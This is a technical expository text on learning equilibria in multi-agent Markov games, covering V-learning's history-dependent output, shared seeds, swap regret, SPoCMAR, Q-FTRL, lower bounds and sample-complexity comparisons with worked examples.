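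Another problem is that the stages may not grow, although the proof assumes that they grow steadily. The rule for their lengths multiplies the current length by $1 + 1/H$ and by a coefficient λ of at most 1, then rounds down. The first stage has $H$ visits, so the next has $\lambda(H+1)$ before rounding. For any λ below 1, this rounds down to at most $H$, so the stages don't grow unless the fluctuations reach a preset maximum. Without that growth, the bonuses don't shrink either.

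The paper's test is a two-player fishing game with two steps, where heavy fishing now makes low stocks more likely later. The players' rewards settled at 19.2 to 19.5 each, more than independent Q-learners earned. The test didn't include V-learning with ordinary stages, and it measured rewards instead of the equilibrium gap, so it provides little evidence about the value of using the aggregate.

The algorithm in *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) fixes the growth problem by making every stage at least one visit longer than the last. It also makes much more use of the aggregate. If an agent knows its own reward function and sees total demand, it can calculate what each of its actions would have earned on that visit. The agent can also predict the next visit's rewards from past totals.

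But the reward at one step is only part of the loss. The rest is the value of the next state, and the agent can't know which state another action would have led to, even with the aggregate, because the transitions can depend on the joint action in any way. The aggregate therefore determines the whole loss only at the last step. With ten steps to go, the reward accounts for a tenth of the loss's range, and the agent learns the rest only for the action it took.

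The theoretical improvement is correspondingly modest. The paper bounds the error of a stage with $c$ visits by $6H\sqrt{A/c}$ in the worst case, where $H$ is the number of remaining steps, and proves that using the aggregate lowers the bound for an ordinary bandit by at least $(2\sqrt{A} - 2.1)/\sqrt{c}$. With ten actions and ten steps to go, the guaranteed reduction is about $4/\sqrt{c}$, while the worst-case bound is about $190/\sqrt{c}$. The total is still $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Another variant removes $A$ from a stage's error, but it needs the aggregate to predict the next state's value almost exactly, with an error of at most about a small constant times $H/\sqrt{A}$.

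The paper's experiment simulates ten households with solar panels and a shared battery. In each of five periods, every household chooses to use 2, 3 or 4 kilowatt-hours. After 20,000 episodes, these were the average equilibrium gaps of the current policies, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 5:

| Method | Equilibrium gap |
|---|---|
| Aggregate used for policies and stage lengths | 0.332 |
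| Aggregate used for stage lengths only | 0.358 |
| Stage-based V-learning | 0.364 |
| Same method without aggregate feedback for policies | 0.372 |
| Independent deep Q-learning | 0.812 |

Using the aggregate for policies lowered the gap by about 9% relative to stage-based V-learning. Adapting the stage lengths alone made little difference. Independent deep Q-learning earned the households the most, 14.6 yuan per episode compared with 12.9 for the new method, but left them with the largest incentive to deviate.

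These gaps are for the policies at the end of training, but the theorem covers only the mixture of old policies. For that mixture, the paper reports a gap of 0.138 for its own method and no figures for the others. The game has 39 states per period, so the bound for a gap of 0.138 is about 19 million episodes, even without its constants and logarithms. The households reached that gap in 20,000 episodes.

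## Turning V-learning's history into a policy, and checking it

When V-learning stops, every agent has a current policy for each state and step. In general these policies are not an equilibrium, and using better bandit algorithms would not change that. Agents draw their actions with private randomness, so their current policies together form a product policy, and a product policy that is an approximate CCE is also an approximate Nash equilibrium. If the last policies were always an approximate CCE, V-learning would find approximate Nash equilibria of any payoff table in polynomial time, and that problem is PPAD-hard.

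The guarantee applies to a mixture of all the policies that the agents used during training. Jin and colleagues define this mixture by describing how to play it.

### Replaying the training history

For every state and step, the agents keep a list of the episodes in which they visited it, and each agent keeps the policy it used on each visit. To play one episode of the output policy after $K$ episodes of training, they do the following:

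1. They draw an episode number $k$ between 1 and $K$, all equally likely.
2. At step $h$ they observe the state $s$ and look up $t$, the number of times they had visited $s$ at step $h$ before episode $k$.
3. They draw one of these $t$ visits, using the training weights $\alpha_t^n$ as probabilities, and change $k$ to the episode in which that visit happened.
4. Each agent draws its action from the policy it used on that visit.
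5. They carry the new $k$ to the next step and return to line 2.

If $t$ is zero, there is no old policy to look up, so Mu and colleagues let the agents act at random for the rest of the episode.

In the example game, where $H = 2$, suppose that player 1 entered in each of the first three episodes and the agents draw $k = 4$. They had visited the starting state three times before episode 4, and the weights of those visits are 1/10, 3/10 and 3/5. If they draw the third visit, $k$ becomes 3 and player 1 uses its first-move policy from episode 3. If it enters, the agents look up the concert state, which they had visited twice before episode 3, with weights 1/4 and 3/4. If they draw the second visit, both players use their concert policies from episode 2.

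The procedure mirrors how the value table was built. On each visit at step $h$, the target included the next state's value as of that episode, which was itself an average over earlier visits to that state. Replaying the lookups step by step unrolls these averages. Without the bonuses, the table's value for the starting state would be a noisy estimate of the procedure's expected return.

Carrying $k$ forward also makes the policy depend on history. Suppose the agents can reach state Z at step 3 through state X, which they visited mostly early in training, or through state Y, which they visited mostly late. They tend to replay earlier policies in Z after X than after Y. An agent's action distribution therefore depends on the draws and on all the states seen so far in the episode, but not on the earlier actions.

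### What the shared seed does

All agents see the same states, so their lists of visits agree. If they also make the draws in lines 1 and 3 from a shared seed, they always replay the same visit without communicating during play. They must receive the seed before the episode starts. With ten steps and $10^8$ training episodes, the seed needs only about 300 random bits, since there are eleven draws of at most 27 bits each.

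The shared seed matters because the regret argument for a CCE applies only when all agents' policies come from the same visit. It gives no guarantee if player 1's policy comes from one visit and player 2's from another.

Suppose that player 1 always enters, and that on half of the recorded visits to the concert state both players always played Bach, and on the other half both always played Stravinsky. The draws give these results:

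| | Both play Bach | Both play Stravinsky | Mismatch | Player 1 gets | Player 1 could get by deviating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared seed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/2 | 5/4 |
| Independent draws | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/4 |

In both rows, player 1's best deviation is to stop. With the seed, player 1 gains nothing by stopping, and the policy is an exact CCE. With independent draws, player 1 gains 1/2 by stopping and player 2 would gain 1/4 by always playing Stravinsky, so the equilibrium gap is the larger gain, 1/2. The training history is the same in both rows, and a longer history with the same mix of visits would not change the gap.

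The CCE guarantee also assumes that a deviating agent ignores the seed. In practice each agent has the seed and can work out which old episode the others are replaying. If it has learned how they played in that episode, it can respond to those policies, which may earn more than any deviation the guarantee covers. Agents with different owners would therefore need a trusted device that keeps the seed secret and tells each agent only its own action.

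### Correlated equilibria from swap regret

In a CCE, an agent that hears its recommended action can still gain by playing a different one. To rule this out, the bandits need low swap regret, which compares the agent's payoff with what it would have earned by replacing each action with the best substitute for that action in hindsight. Ordinary (external) regret allows only one substitute for all actions. When all agents have low swap regret, their average play is an approximate CE, by the same argument that connects external regret to CCEs.

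A standard way to get low swap regret is to run one ordinary bandit for each action. Mu and colleagues do this in the CE version of their algorithm. The bandit for action $a$ returns a distribution $q(\cdot \mid a)$, and the agent solves for a distribution $p$ that satisfies

$$p(b) = \sum_a p(a)\, q(b \mid a) \quad \text{for every action } b.$$

The agent draws a bandit from $p$, draws an action from that bandit's distribution, and updates only that bandit. If the Bach bandit's distribution gives Bach probability 0.9 and the Stravinsky bandit's gives it 0.4, then $p$ puts 0.8 on Bach, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. This equation makes the agent as likely to play an action as to draw that action's bandit. Each bandit's external regret then bounds what the agent could have gained by replacing that bandit's action with any one other action.

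The price is that the bandits share the data. After $T$ rounds with $A$ actions, a bandit that the agent consulted $T_a$ times has a regret of about $\sqrt{A\,T_a}$. The sum over all bandits is largest if they share the rounds equally, when it is $A\sqrt{T}$, compared with $\sqrt{AT}$ for a single bandit. The number of rounds grows with the square of this, so $A$ becomes $A^2$. Jin and colleagues accordingly prove that V-learning with such bandits finds an ε-approximate CE in

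$$\frac{H^5SA^2}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ episodes},$$

with the same procedure for playing the output. The CE algorithm in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* needs $H^6SA^2/\varepsilon^2$, and Song, Mei and Bai put the extra factor of $H$ down to their different swap-regret method.

With two actions per agent, the change of bandit isn't needed. The only substitutions are Bach for Stravinsky and Stravinsky for Bach, and external regret bounds the gain from each, so swap regret is at most twice external regret. Ordinary V-learning therefore already leads to an approximate CE in the example game.

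### Zero-sum games need no seed

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can draw separately and may replay different episodes. Jin and colleagues prove that the two policies still form an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium after $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the same number as for a CCE. This holds because, as the first section explains, the players' marginal policies in a zero-sum CCE are optimal against each other.

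A history like the one in the concert example can't arise here with low regret. Suppose two players of matching pennies both showed Heads on half of the visits and both showed Tails on the other half. Player 2 would have lost every time, but could have won half the time by always showing Heads. In the concert game the same pattern leaves no regret, because both players want to match.

### How much the agents must store

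Jin and colleagues count $HSK\sum_i A_i$ numbers for all agents together, one full set of policies per episode. A table of joint action probabilities needs $HS\prod_i A_i$. For ten steps, 100 states, ten actions per agent and $10^8$ episodes, the number of agents decides which is smaller:

| Agents | Policies from every episode | Joint action table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 \times 10^{12}$ | $10^5$ |
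| 10 | $10^{13}$ | $10^{13}$ |
| 12 | $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ | $10^{15}$ |

The agents can store fewer numbers than the middle column lists, because they visit one state at each step of an episode and only the policy for that state changes. Storing just the changes takes $HK\sum_i A_i$ numbers, which is 100 times fewer here. For two agents that is still $2 \times 10^{10}$ numbers, whereas the game's joint table has 100,000.

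### A Markov policy for zero-sum games

For two-player zero-sum games, Jin and colleagues get rid of the history with a small change to the algorithm, which they call monotonic V-learning. The values in the table may now only fall:

$$V_h(s) \leftarrow \min\{H + 1 - h,\ \tilde{V}_h(s),\ V_h(s)\}.$$

Keeping the lowest estimate so far is safe in a zero-sum game because all of its Nash equilibria have the same value. With high probability, every estimate is an upper bound on that value, so the lowest is the closest to it.

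After training, each player averages its own past policies at each state and step. Player 1 uses the weights $\alpha_t^n$ to average over the visits up to the one at which player 2's value there last fell, and player 2 does the same with player 1's value. Player 2's value at that visit is an upper bound on what player 2 could earn against this average. The bound still holds when player 1 plays its averages at the next step, because the next-step values used in the targets have not risen since.

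Each player ends up with one Markov policy, which takes $HSA_i$ numbers to store, and the bound on episodes stays the same. In the two-agent case above, each player's policy takes 10,000 numbers. The players must exchange one message at the end of training, because each needs to know when the other's values last fell.

This doesn't carry over to general-sum games. Suppose the players in the concert game match on Stravinsky for a long time, so that player 1's value for that state falls to 1, and then switch to Bach. The state is now worth 2 to player 1, but the monotone rule would keep the value at 1, so player 1 would stop when it should enter. Averaging each player's policies separately also loses the correlation, as independent draws do.

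### SPoCMAR: a Markov CCE without joint-action tables

Multi-Nash-VI produces Markov CCEs of general-sum games, but its sample complexity bound contains the product of the players' action counts. SPoCMAR (Stage-based Policy Cover for Multi-Agent Learning with Rmax), by Daskalakis and colleagues, was the first algorithm to avoid both this product and history-dependent policies. Its output policy depends on the step as well as the state, so the hardness of computing stationary CCEs does not apply.

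V-learning's output depends on history because it learns all steps at once, so the data at step $h$ come from many different policies for step $h+1$. SPoCMAR learns one step at a time, starting with the last, and keeps the later policies fixed while it learns the earlier ones. The agents must then reach the states at step $h$ often enough before they have learned how to play the steps leading there. They do so with a policy cover, a stored collection of policies, each of which reaches a particular state at a particular step with probability at least about $p$.

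The algorithm works in stages. It keeps a list of well-visited pairs of state and step, which is empty at first. Each stage goes as follows:

1. At step $H$, every agent starts a new bandit in each state.
2. For each cover policy for this step, and also for the policy of acting at random, the agents play $N$ episodes. They follow the given policy until they reach the step and then let their bandits choose.
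3. In well-visited states, the loss for the bandit combines the reward with the next state's value from this same stage. In other states the loss is constant.
4. The new joint policy for a state is to pick one of the recorded visits at random, all equally likely, and repeat the joint action played then. The state's value is the average over these visits of the reward plus the next state's value. A state that isn't well visited gets the highest possible value, $H + 1 - h$.
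5. The agents repeat lines 1 to 4 for the step before, and so on back to step 1. The policies for all steps together form one Markov joint policy.
6. They play this policy for some more episodes and count how often it reaches each pair. If it reaches any new pair with a frequency of at least $p$, they mark that pair as well visited, add the policy to the cover for it, and start another stage. Otherwise they stop and output the policy.

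The high values in line 4 replace V-learning's bonuses and attract the agents to rarely visited states, as in R-max. The proof compares the real game with a modified one, in which every pair that isn't well visited leads to the highest reward for the rest of the episode. The output is an approximate CCE of the modified game. A deviation can't earn more in the real game than in the modified one, and the output earns nearly the same in both because it rarely reaches the altered states. The guarantee holds only from the start of the game. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that learners who collect data by playing can't learn an equilibrium that holds from every state, since they may hardly reach some states.

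SPoCMAR needs

$$\frac{H^{10}S^3A}{\varepsilon^3} \text{ episodes}.$$

A rough count explains the powers of $S$ and ε. Each stage adds at least one of the $HS$ pairs to the list, so there are at most about $HS$ stages. In each stage, the agents play $N$ episodes for each of $H$ steps and up to $S + 1$ policies, which gives about $H^2S^2N$ episodes in total. The pairs that the agents miss may lower the reward by up to $HS \times p \times H$, so $p$ must be about $\varepsilon/(H^2S)$. A cover policy may then reach its state only $pN$ times, and the bandit there needs visits proportional to $A/\varepsilon^2$. So $N$ grows like $SA/\varepsilon^3$, and the total like $S^3A/\varepsilon^3$.

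Two papers from February 2023 considerably reduced the number of episodes needed. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) runs a separate bandit in every state and keeps an optimistic value estimate, with a bonus that depends on the expected number of visits. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (2023) replays earlier policies to collect data. Both need $H^6S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for a Markov CCE. The second also finds a Markov CE in $H^6S^2A^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the first such bound that avoids the product of the players' action counts. *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) still lists the 2023 bound as the best for a Markov CCE.

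| Method | Output | Episodes for a CCE | With $H = 10$, $S = 100$, $A = 10$, $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-learning | Depends on history | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^8$ |
| SPoCMAR | Markov | $H^{10}S^3A/\varepsilon^3$ | $10^{17}$ |
| The two 2023 methods | Markov | $H^6S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{11}$ |

In the best of these bounds, learning a Markov output thus takes $HS$ times as many samples as V-learning. SPoCMAR's cover policies are also correlated, so its agents need a shared seed throughout training, whereas V-learning's agents need one only to play the output. Apart from this, each SPoCMAR agent sees only the states, its own actions and its own rewards.

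### Computing the equilibrium gap

If a joint policy is Markov and we know the game, we can check exactly whether the policy is an approximate equilibrium. For each agent, we fix the others' policies and run the best-response recursion from the first section once. Daskalakis and colleagues note that this check is efficient for every type of Markov equilibrium they consider, including the stationary ones that are PPAD-hard to find.

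The check works for correlated Markov policies because the agents make a fresh joint draw at every step, so a deviator learns nothing from the past about later draws. To check for a CE, we treat the recommended action as part of the state. The deviator then has $SA_i$ states per step instead of $S$, and the calculation is otherwise the same.

Averaging over the others' actions can account for most of the computation. In the smart-grid game of Mu and colleagues, the nine other households have $3^9 = 19{,}683$ joint actions in each state. But rewards and transitions depend only on how many households choose each of the three consumption levels, and nine households can split among three levels in only 55 ways.

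If we don't know the game, we can fix the other agents' policies and let a single-agent algorithm with a guarantee learn agent $i$'s best response by playing. This takes about $H^3SA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, as in Nash-CA. With ten agents in the case above, checking them all takes about $10^7$ episodes, fewer than V-learning's $10^8$.

### Checking a policy with a hidden seed

V-learning's own output is harder to check. The other players' actions depend on which episode they are replaying. A deviating player can't see which one it is, but can guess from what they have done so far. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) shows that even against a mixture of Markov policies, the best response is in general not Markov.

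For example, suppose two players play matching pennies twice, and player 1 earns 1 for each match. On half of the draws player 2 plays Heads both times, and on the other half Tails both times. A deviator that looks only at the current state and step matches half the time and earns 1 on average. A deviator that remembers player 2's first move always matches at the second step and earns 3/2 on average. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and so does the work of finding the best response by going through all of them.

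An upper bound on the gap is easier to compute. As in the proof for V-learning, we can tell the deviator after each step which visit the others replayed, which can only help it. For agent $i$ at state $s$ and step $h$, let $k_t$ be the episode of the $t$th visit, and update one number per action for each recorded visit:

$$G_t(a) = (1 - \alpha_t)\, G_{t-1}(a) + \alpha_t\, \mathbb{E}\left[ r_{i,h}(s, a, \boldsymbol{a}_{-i}) + U_{h+1}^{k_t}(s') \right].$$

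The expectation is over the others' policies on that visit and over the next state. $U_h^k(s)$ is the largest $G_t(a)$ over actions, where $t$ counts the visits before episode $k$. Computing these values backward from the last step gives $U_1^k(s_1)$, whose average over all $K$ episodes is at least what any deviation can earn. Subtracting what the agent earns by obeying gives the upper bound on its gain from deviating. The calculation is V-learning's update with exact averages instead of samples and a maximum instead of a bandit, so it goes through the history only once per step. But it requires the rewards, the transition probabilities and everyone's stored policies.

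The agents' own value tables also give, with high probability, an upper bound on what a deviation can earn. At realistic sizes this bound is too loose to be of much use. In the smart-grid game, with five steps, 39 states per step, three actions and 20,000 episodes, the theoretical error $\sqrt{H^5SA/K}$ is about 4.3, and an agent can earn at most 5 in total.

In large games, the usual method is to freeze the policies and train a deviator with an ordinary learning algorithm that has no guarantee. The best response gains at least as much as this deviator, so the deviator's measured gain is a lower bound on the gap, apart from noise in measuring the payoffs. A large gain proves that the policy isn't an equilibrium, but a small one may only mean that the deviator learned badly or, against a hidden seed, that it had no memory. In the pennies example, a perfectly trained deviator without memory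 would miss half a point of the possible payoff.

### What the simulations measured

Mu and colleagues report smart-grid gaps of 0.332 for the current policies and 0.138 for the mixture of old ones, averaged over five random seeds. The spread between seeds was 0.006 for the current policies and 0.0001 for the mixture, which averages over thousands of episodes.

The two figures measure slightly different things. The current policies are independent and Markov, so a deviator faces an ordinary decision process, and 0.332 is the gap from a Nash equilibrium. Mu and colleagues state that they evaluated the mixture using the shared historical index. If this means that the deviator learned the index after each step, as in the upper bound above, the true gap is at most 0.138. They didn't test the mixture with independent draws, which would have shown how much the seed contributes in this game.

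Average reward was a poor predictor of the gap. A fixed rule that uses more electricity when renewable output is high earned 13.0 yuan per household and episode, slightly more than the current policies' 12.9 yuan, but its gap was 1.678, about five times their 0.332. Two established deep-learning methods, multi-agent and independent soft actor-critic, were close to the current policies on both measures, earning about 12.6 yuan with gaps of 0.376 and 0.383.

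Huang and colleagues report fishing-game rewards from the policies used during training, which their theorem doesn't cover. They could easily have checked the gap, since the game has two players, two steps, two states and two actions, and a best response to the current policies takes a few lines of arithmetic.

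## How many samples are needed

The table below lists the bounds for general-sum games from the previous sections, plus three for learners with a simulator. The last column evaluates the bounds for ten agents with ten actions each, ten states, ten steps per episode and a permitted error of 1, which is a tenth of the most an agent can earn in an episode.

| Method | Equilibrium | Output | Bound | The case |
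|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning from play, in episodes** | | | | |
| Multi-Nash-VI | Nash, CE or CCE | Markov | $H^4S^2\prod A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{16}$ |
| SPoCMAR | CCE | Markov | $H^{10}S^3A/\varepsilon^3$ | $10^{14}$ |
| The two 2023 methods | CCE | Markov | $H^6S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^9$ |
| V-learning, swap regret | CE | History and shared seed | $H^5SA^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^8$ |
| V-learning | CCE | History and shared seed | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^7$ |
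| Lower bound | Nash, CE or CCE | Any | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^5$ |
| **Generative model, in transitions** | | | | |
| Plug-in method | Nash or CCE | Markov | $H^4S\prod A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{15}$ |
| Q-FTRL | CCE | Markov | $H^4S\sum A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^7$ |
| Lower bound | Nash, CE or CCE | Any | $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^6$ |

The table counts episodes for learning from play and transitions for the simulator. V-learning's $10^7$ episodes are $10^8$ transitions, ten times Q-FTRL's $10^7$. The two lower bounds are both $10^6$ transitions after conversion. The simulator results are also slightly stronger, because they bound the largest equilibrium gap over all starting states, while the results for learning from play bound only the gap at $s_1$.

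### What the constants and logarithms do

All these figures leave out constants and logarithms, and the theorems rarely give the constants. The omitted factors could account for the tenfold difference between V-learning and Q-FTRL, but not for the $10^9$-fold difference between Multi-Nash-VI and V-learning.

Including the logarithms can change these figures substantially. If every unknown constant is 1 and the allowed failure probability is 1%, the single logarithm in V-learning's bound is about 33, which raises the bound to about $3 \times 10^8$ episodes, or $3 \times 10^9$ transitions. Q-FTRL's bound contains the fourth power of a logarithm, which is about a million, so its $10^7$ transitions become $10^{13}$. V-learning then has the smaller bound, whereas Q-FTRL had the smaller one without the logarithms.

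Logarithms also change the comparison between the two simulator methods. In the table, which omits them, Q-FTRL needs fewer samples than the plug-in method when there are two or more agents. With the logarithms included, the plug-in method has the smaller bound for up to six agents with ten actions each. The power of the logarithm in Q-FTRL's bound comes from the proof, and Q-FTRL may need far fewer samples in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

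### The plug-in method

With a simulator, the obvious approach is to estimate the whole game and solve it. For every state, step and joint action, the learner samples $N$ next states and records how often each one occurs. It then computes a Nash equilibrium or a CCE of the game with these frequencies as transition probabilities. Chen and colleagues credit the analysis to two earlier papers, from 2020 and 2024.

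About $N = H^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples per entry are enough, or 1,000 in our case. A cruder analysis gives $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, because the values at the next step can differ by up to $H$, so their estimated average is off by about $H/\sqrt{N}$, and the errors add up to $H^2/\sqrt{N}$ over $H$ steps. But the total reward in an episode is at most $H$, so the next state's value can't vary by $H$ at every step. The variances over the $H$ steps add up to at most about $H^2$ rather than $H^3$, which reduces the number of samples by a factor of $H$. The theorem holds for errors up to $\sqrt{H}$, about 3.2 here.

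The simulator also removes one of Multi-Nash-VI's two factors of $S$. If the learner solves the estimated game backwards, the values at step $h+1$ depend only on samples from later steps, which are independent of the samples at step $h$. The errors in those values are therefore independent of the sampling errors at step $h$.

The product of the action counts remains because there are $SH\prod A_i$ entries, or $10^{12}$ in our case. A similar factor is unavoidable for Nash equilibria. Chen, Cheng and Tang proved in 2015 that even in one-shot games with two actions per player, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium takes a number of payoff queries that is nearly exponential in the number of players. The lower bounds in the table are therefore far too low for Nash equilibria of games with many agents.

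### Q-FTRL samples from each agent's own viewpoint

To learn a CCE, an agent needs only the average result of each of its own actions against the others' current policies. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact in its algorithm, Q-FTRL, which is named after Q-learning and follow-the-regularized-leader, the rule that V-learning's bandits use.

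The algorithm starts at the last step and finishes each step before moving to the one before. At step $h$ it runs $K$ rounds, with all policies uniform at first. In round $k$, each agent $i$ does the following in every state $s$:

1. For each of its own actions $a_i$, it calls the simulator once. The other agents' actions in that call are random draws from their current policies. The agent notes its reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
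2. It computes a target for each action and updates its table, which has one entry per state and own action:

$$q^k(s, a_i) = r + \hat{V}_{i,h+1}(s'), \qquad Q^k(s, a_i) = (1 - \alpha_k)\,Q^{k-1}(s, a_i) + \alpha_k\, q^k(s, a_i).$$

3. It sets its policy for the next round to

$$\pi_i^{k+1}(a_i \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\eta_{k+1}\, Q^k(s, a_i)\right), \qquad \eta_{k+1} = \sqrt{\frac{\log K}{\alpha_k H}}.$$

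The concert state of the example game, with halved payoffs and $K = 1{,}000$, shows one round. Both players start at 1/2, and the first learning rate is 1, so the table entries equal the first samples:

| Who calls | Own action | Other's sampled action | Payoff | New probability of own action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Bach | Bach | 1 | 0.87 |
| Player 1 | Stravinsky | Bach | 0 | 0.13 |
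| Player 2 | Bach | Stravinsky | 0 | 0.13 |
| Player 2 | Stravinsky | Stravinsky | 1 | 0.87 |

In the next round, player 1's calls will mostly pair its actions with Stravinsky and player 2's will mostly pair its actions with Bach, so both will find their favourite less attractive. The sampling adapts to what the others have learned. This saves no calls here, because four calls also cover all four joint actions. With ten agents and ten actions each, a round takes 100 calls per state, compared with ten billion to cover every joint action.

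In V-learning, each bandit observes the result of one action per visit and has to estimate the results of the others. In Q-FTRL, each agent gets a sample for every one of its actions, so its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. Collecting these samples takes each agent $A_i$ calls in step 1.

### The bonus, and the count

After $K$ rounds at step $h$, each agent records a value for every state and uses it as the next-state value at step $h-1$:

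$$\hat{V}_{i,h}(s) = \min\left\{ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k^K \sum_{a_i} \pi_i^k(a_i \mid s)\, q^k(s, a_i) + \beta_{i,h}(s),\; H - h + 1 \right\}.$$

The weights $\alpha_k^K$ follow from the learning rates as in V-learning. The bonus $\beta$ has no exploring to do, since the simulator can reach every state. Its job is to keep the recorded value at least as high as what the agent could have earned with its best fixed action against the same samples. The agent fell short of that by its regret, so the bonus has to cover the regret. Up to logarithms,

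$$\beta_{i,h}(s) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{KH}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k^K\, \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_i^k}\!\left(q^k(s, \cdot)\right) + \sqrt{\frac{H}{K}}.$$

The variance measures how much the targets differ between the actions the agent was likely to take. If the agent had nearly settled on one action, the variance is close to zero and only the second term is left.

Most of the technical work in Li and colleagues' paper is the proof of a regret bound of this form, which uses the variance. Earlier bounds for follow-the-regularized-leader use the square of the largest loss, which is $H^2$ here. With $H^2$ and the best choice of $\eta$, the regret is about $H/\sqrt{K}$ per step and $H^2/\sqrt{K}$ over an episode, so $K$ would have to be $H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

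When the bonus uses the variance, its second term contributes $\sqrt{H/K}$ at each of $H$ steps, or $\sqrt{H^3/K}$ in total. The first term depends on the variance of the next state's value, which is $\mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}^2] - (\mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}])^2$. Since $V_h$ differs from $\mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}]$ by a reward of at most 1 and some small errors, the subtracted square equals $V_h^2$ to within about $H$. When we sum the variances over the steps, the squares cancel from one step to the next, leaving about $H$ per step and at most about $H^2$ in total. Dividing by $\sqrt{KH}$ gives $\sqrt{H^3/K}$ again.

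The proof also has to bound the sampling noise in two other quantities, the value of the best deviation and the value of the output policy itself, and both are about $\sqrt{H^3/K}$ by the same cancellation. So $K = H^3/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough. Each round takes $S\sum A_i$ calls at each of $H$ steps, which gives

$$\frac{H^3}{\varepsilon^2} \times H \times S\sum_{i=1}^m A_i = \frac{H^4S\sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ transitions}.$$

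In our case this is 1,000 rounds of 1,000 calls at each of ten steps. The bound holds for every ε up to $H$, with no burn-in.

Working backwards also keeps the learning rate from costing a factor of $H$. The next step's values are final before step $h$ begins, so Q-FTRL doesn't have to favour the last $1/H$ of its data as V-learning does. Its learning rate is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{c\log K}{k - 1 + c\log K},$$

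with $c$ at least 24, so it relies on roughly the last $1/(c \log K)$ of the rounds. This replaces a factor of $H$ with a logarithm, which is an improvement only for long episodes. With $K = 10^9$, about what the theorem asks for in our case once we include its logarithms, $c\log K$ is about 500. Q-FTRL then forgets much faster than V-learning with $H = 10$.

At every step, the agents draw a round $k$ afresh with probability $\alpha_k^K$ and all play their policies from that round, so the output policy is Markov. They need shared randomness for these draws, as in V-learning. In a two-player zero-sum game, each agent can average its own policies instead, which gives an approximate Nash equilibrium after the same number of samples.

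### Lower bounds from a game where only one agent matters

To prove that every learner needs many samples, we only need a family of games that are hard for all learners. Li and colleagues build one by taking decision processes that are hard for one agent and adding players who can't affect the game.

In the worst case, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium, CE or CCE takes at least as many samples as finding a nearly optimal policy for a single-agent decision process. This follows from a game in which agent 1, the agent with the most actions, plays such a process. The other agents keep their action sets, but their choices affect neither the rewards nor the transitions. One of them receives the negative of agent 1's reward, which makes the game zero-sum, and the rest receive nothing. No other agent can gain by deviating, so the equilibrium gap is the amount by which agent 1 falls short of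 its best policy. Any method that finds an approximate equilibrium of this game therefore also finds a nearly optimal policy for the decision process.

A hard decision process works roughly like this. The agent earns 1 per step for as long as it stays in its state. At every step, it drops into an empty state with a probability of about $1/H$ and earns nothing more. In each state and at each step, one of the $A$ actions has a slightly lower chance of dropping, by δ. Missing the good action costs about $H$ rewards with probability δ, and missing it at all $H$ steps costs about $\delta H^2$. For the error to matter, δ must be about $\varepsilon/H^2$. Detecting a difference of δ in an event with probability $1/H$ takes about

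$$\frac{1/H}{\delta^2} = \frac{H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. In our case the agent has to tell a 10% chance from a 9% chance, which takes about 1,000 samples. It must do so for each of $HSA$ combinations of step, state and action, and the total is $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ transitions. A learner that plays episodes gets one try at each step per episode, so it needs $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

The formal lower bound includes a small unspecified constant factor. With fewer samples than this bound, every method fails on some game in the family with probability at least 1/4.

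The agents in this construction don't interact, so the bound shows only that learning an equilibrium is at least as hard as learning to act alone. Proving that interaction makes the problem harder would require a different construction.

### Faster rates when agents see exact values

The $1/\varepsilon^2$ in these bounds means that the error falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ samples. In other results the error falls like $1/T$ after $T$ rounds, so an error of 0.01 would take 100 rounds instead of 10,000. The faster results assume that in every round each agent sees the exact expected loss of each of its actions against the others' current policies.

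With such feedback, an agent can exploit the fact that the others are learners too and change their policies only a little at a time. The last loss is then a good prediction of the next. Optimistic Hedge, the standard method of this kind, updates its policy by

$$\pi^{t+1}(a) \propto \pi^t(a)\, \exp\left(-\eta\left(2\ell^t(a) - \ell^{t-1}(a)\right)\right),$$

which counts the latest loss twice and takes back the previous one. Its regret comes from prediction errors, and these shrink as the agents settle down.

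In one-shot games with many players, researchers lowered the bound on an agent's total regret from about $T^{1/4}$ in 2015 to a power of $\log T$ in 2021. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, proves that the regret of plain Optimistic Hedge stays below a constant for any $T$, so the CCE gap of the average play is at most a constant divided by $T$. The proof does not give the constant's value. For a modified algorithm called HOOD, Ha lists an explicit bound of $n^3\log^2 d$ for $n$ players with $d$ actions each, which is about 5,300 for ten players with ten actions each. Ignoring the constants in both bounds, the ordinary bound of $\sqrt{T\log d}$ is smaller than this for roughly the first twelve million rounds.

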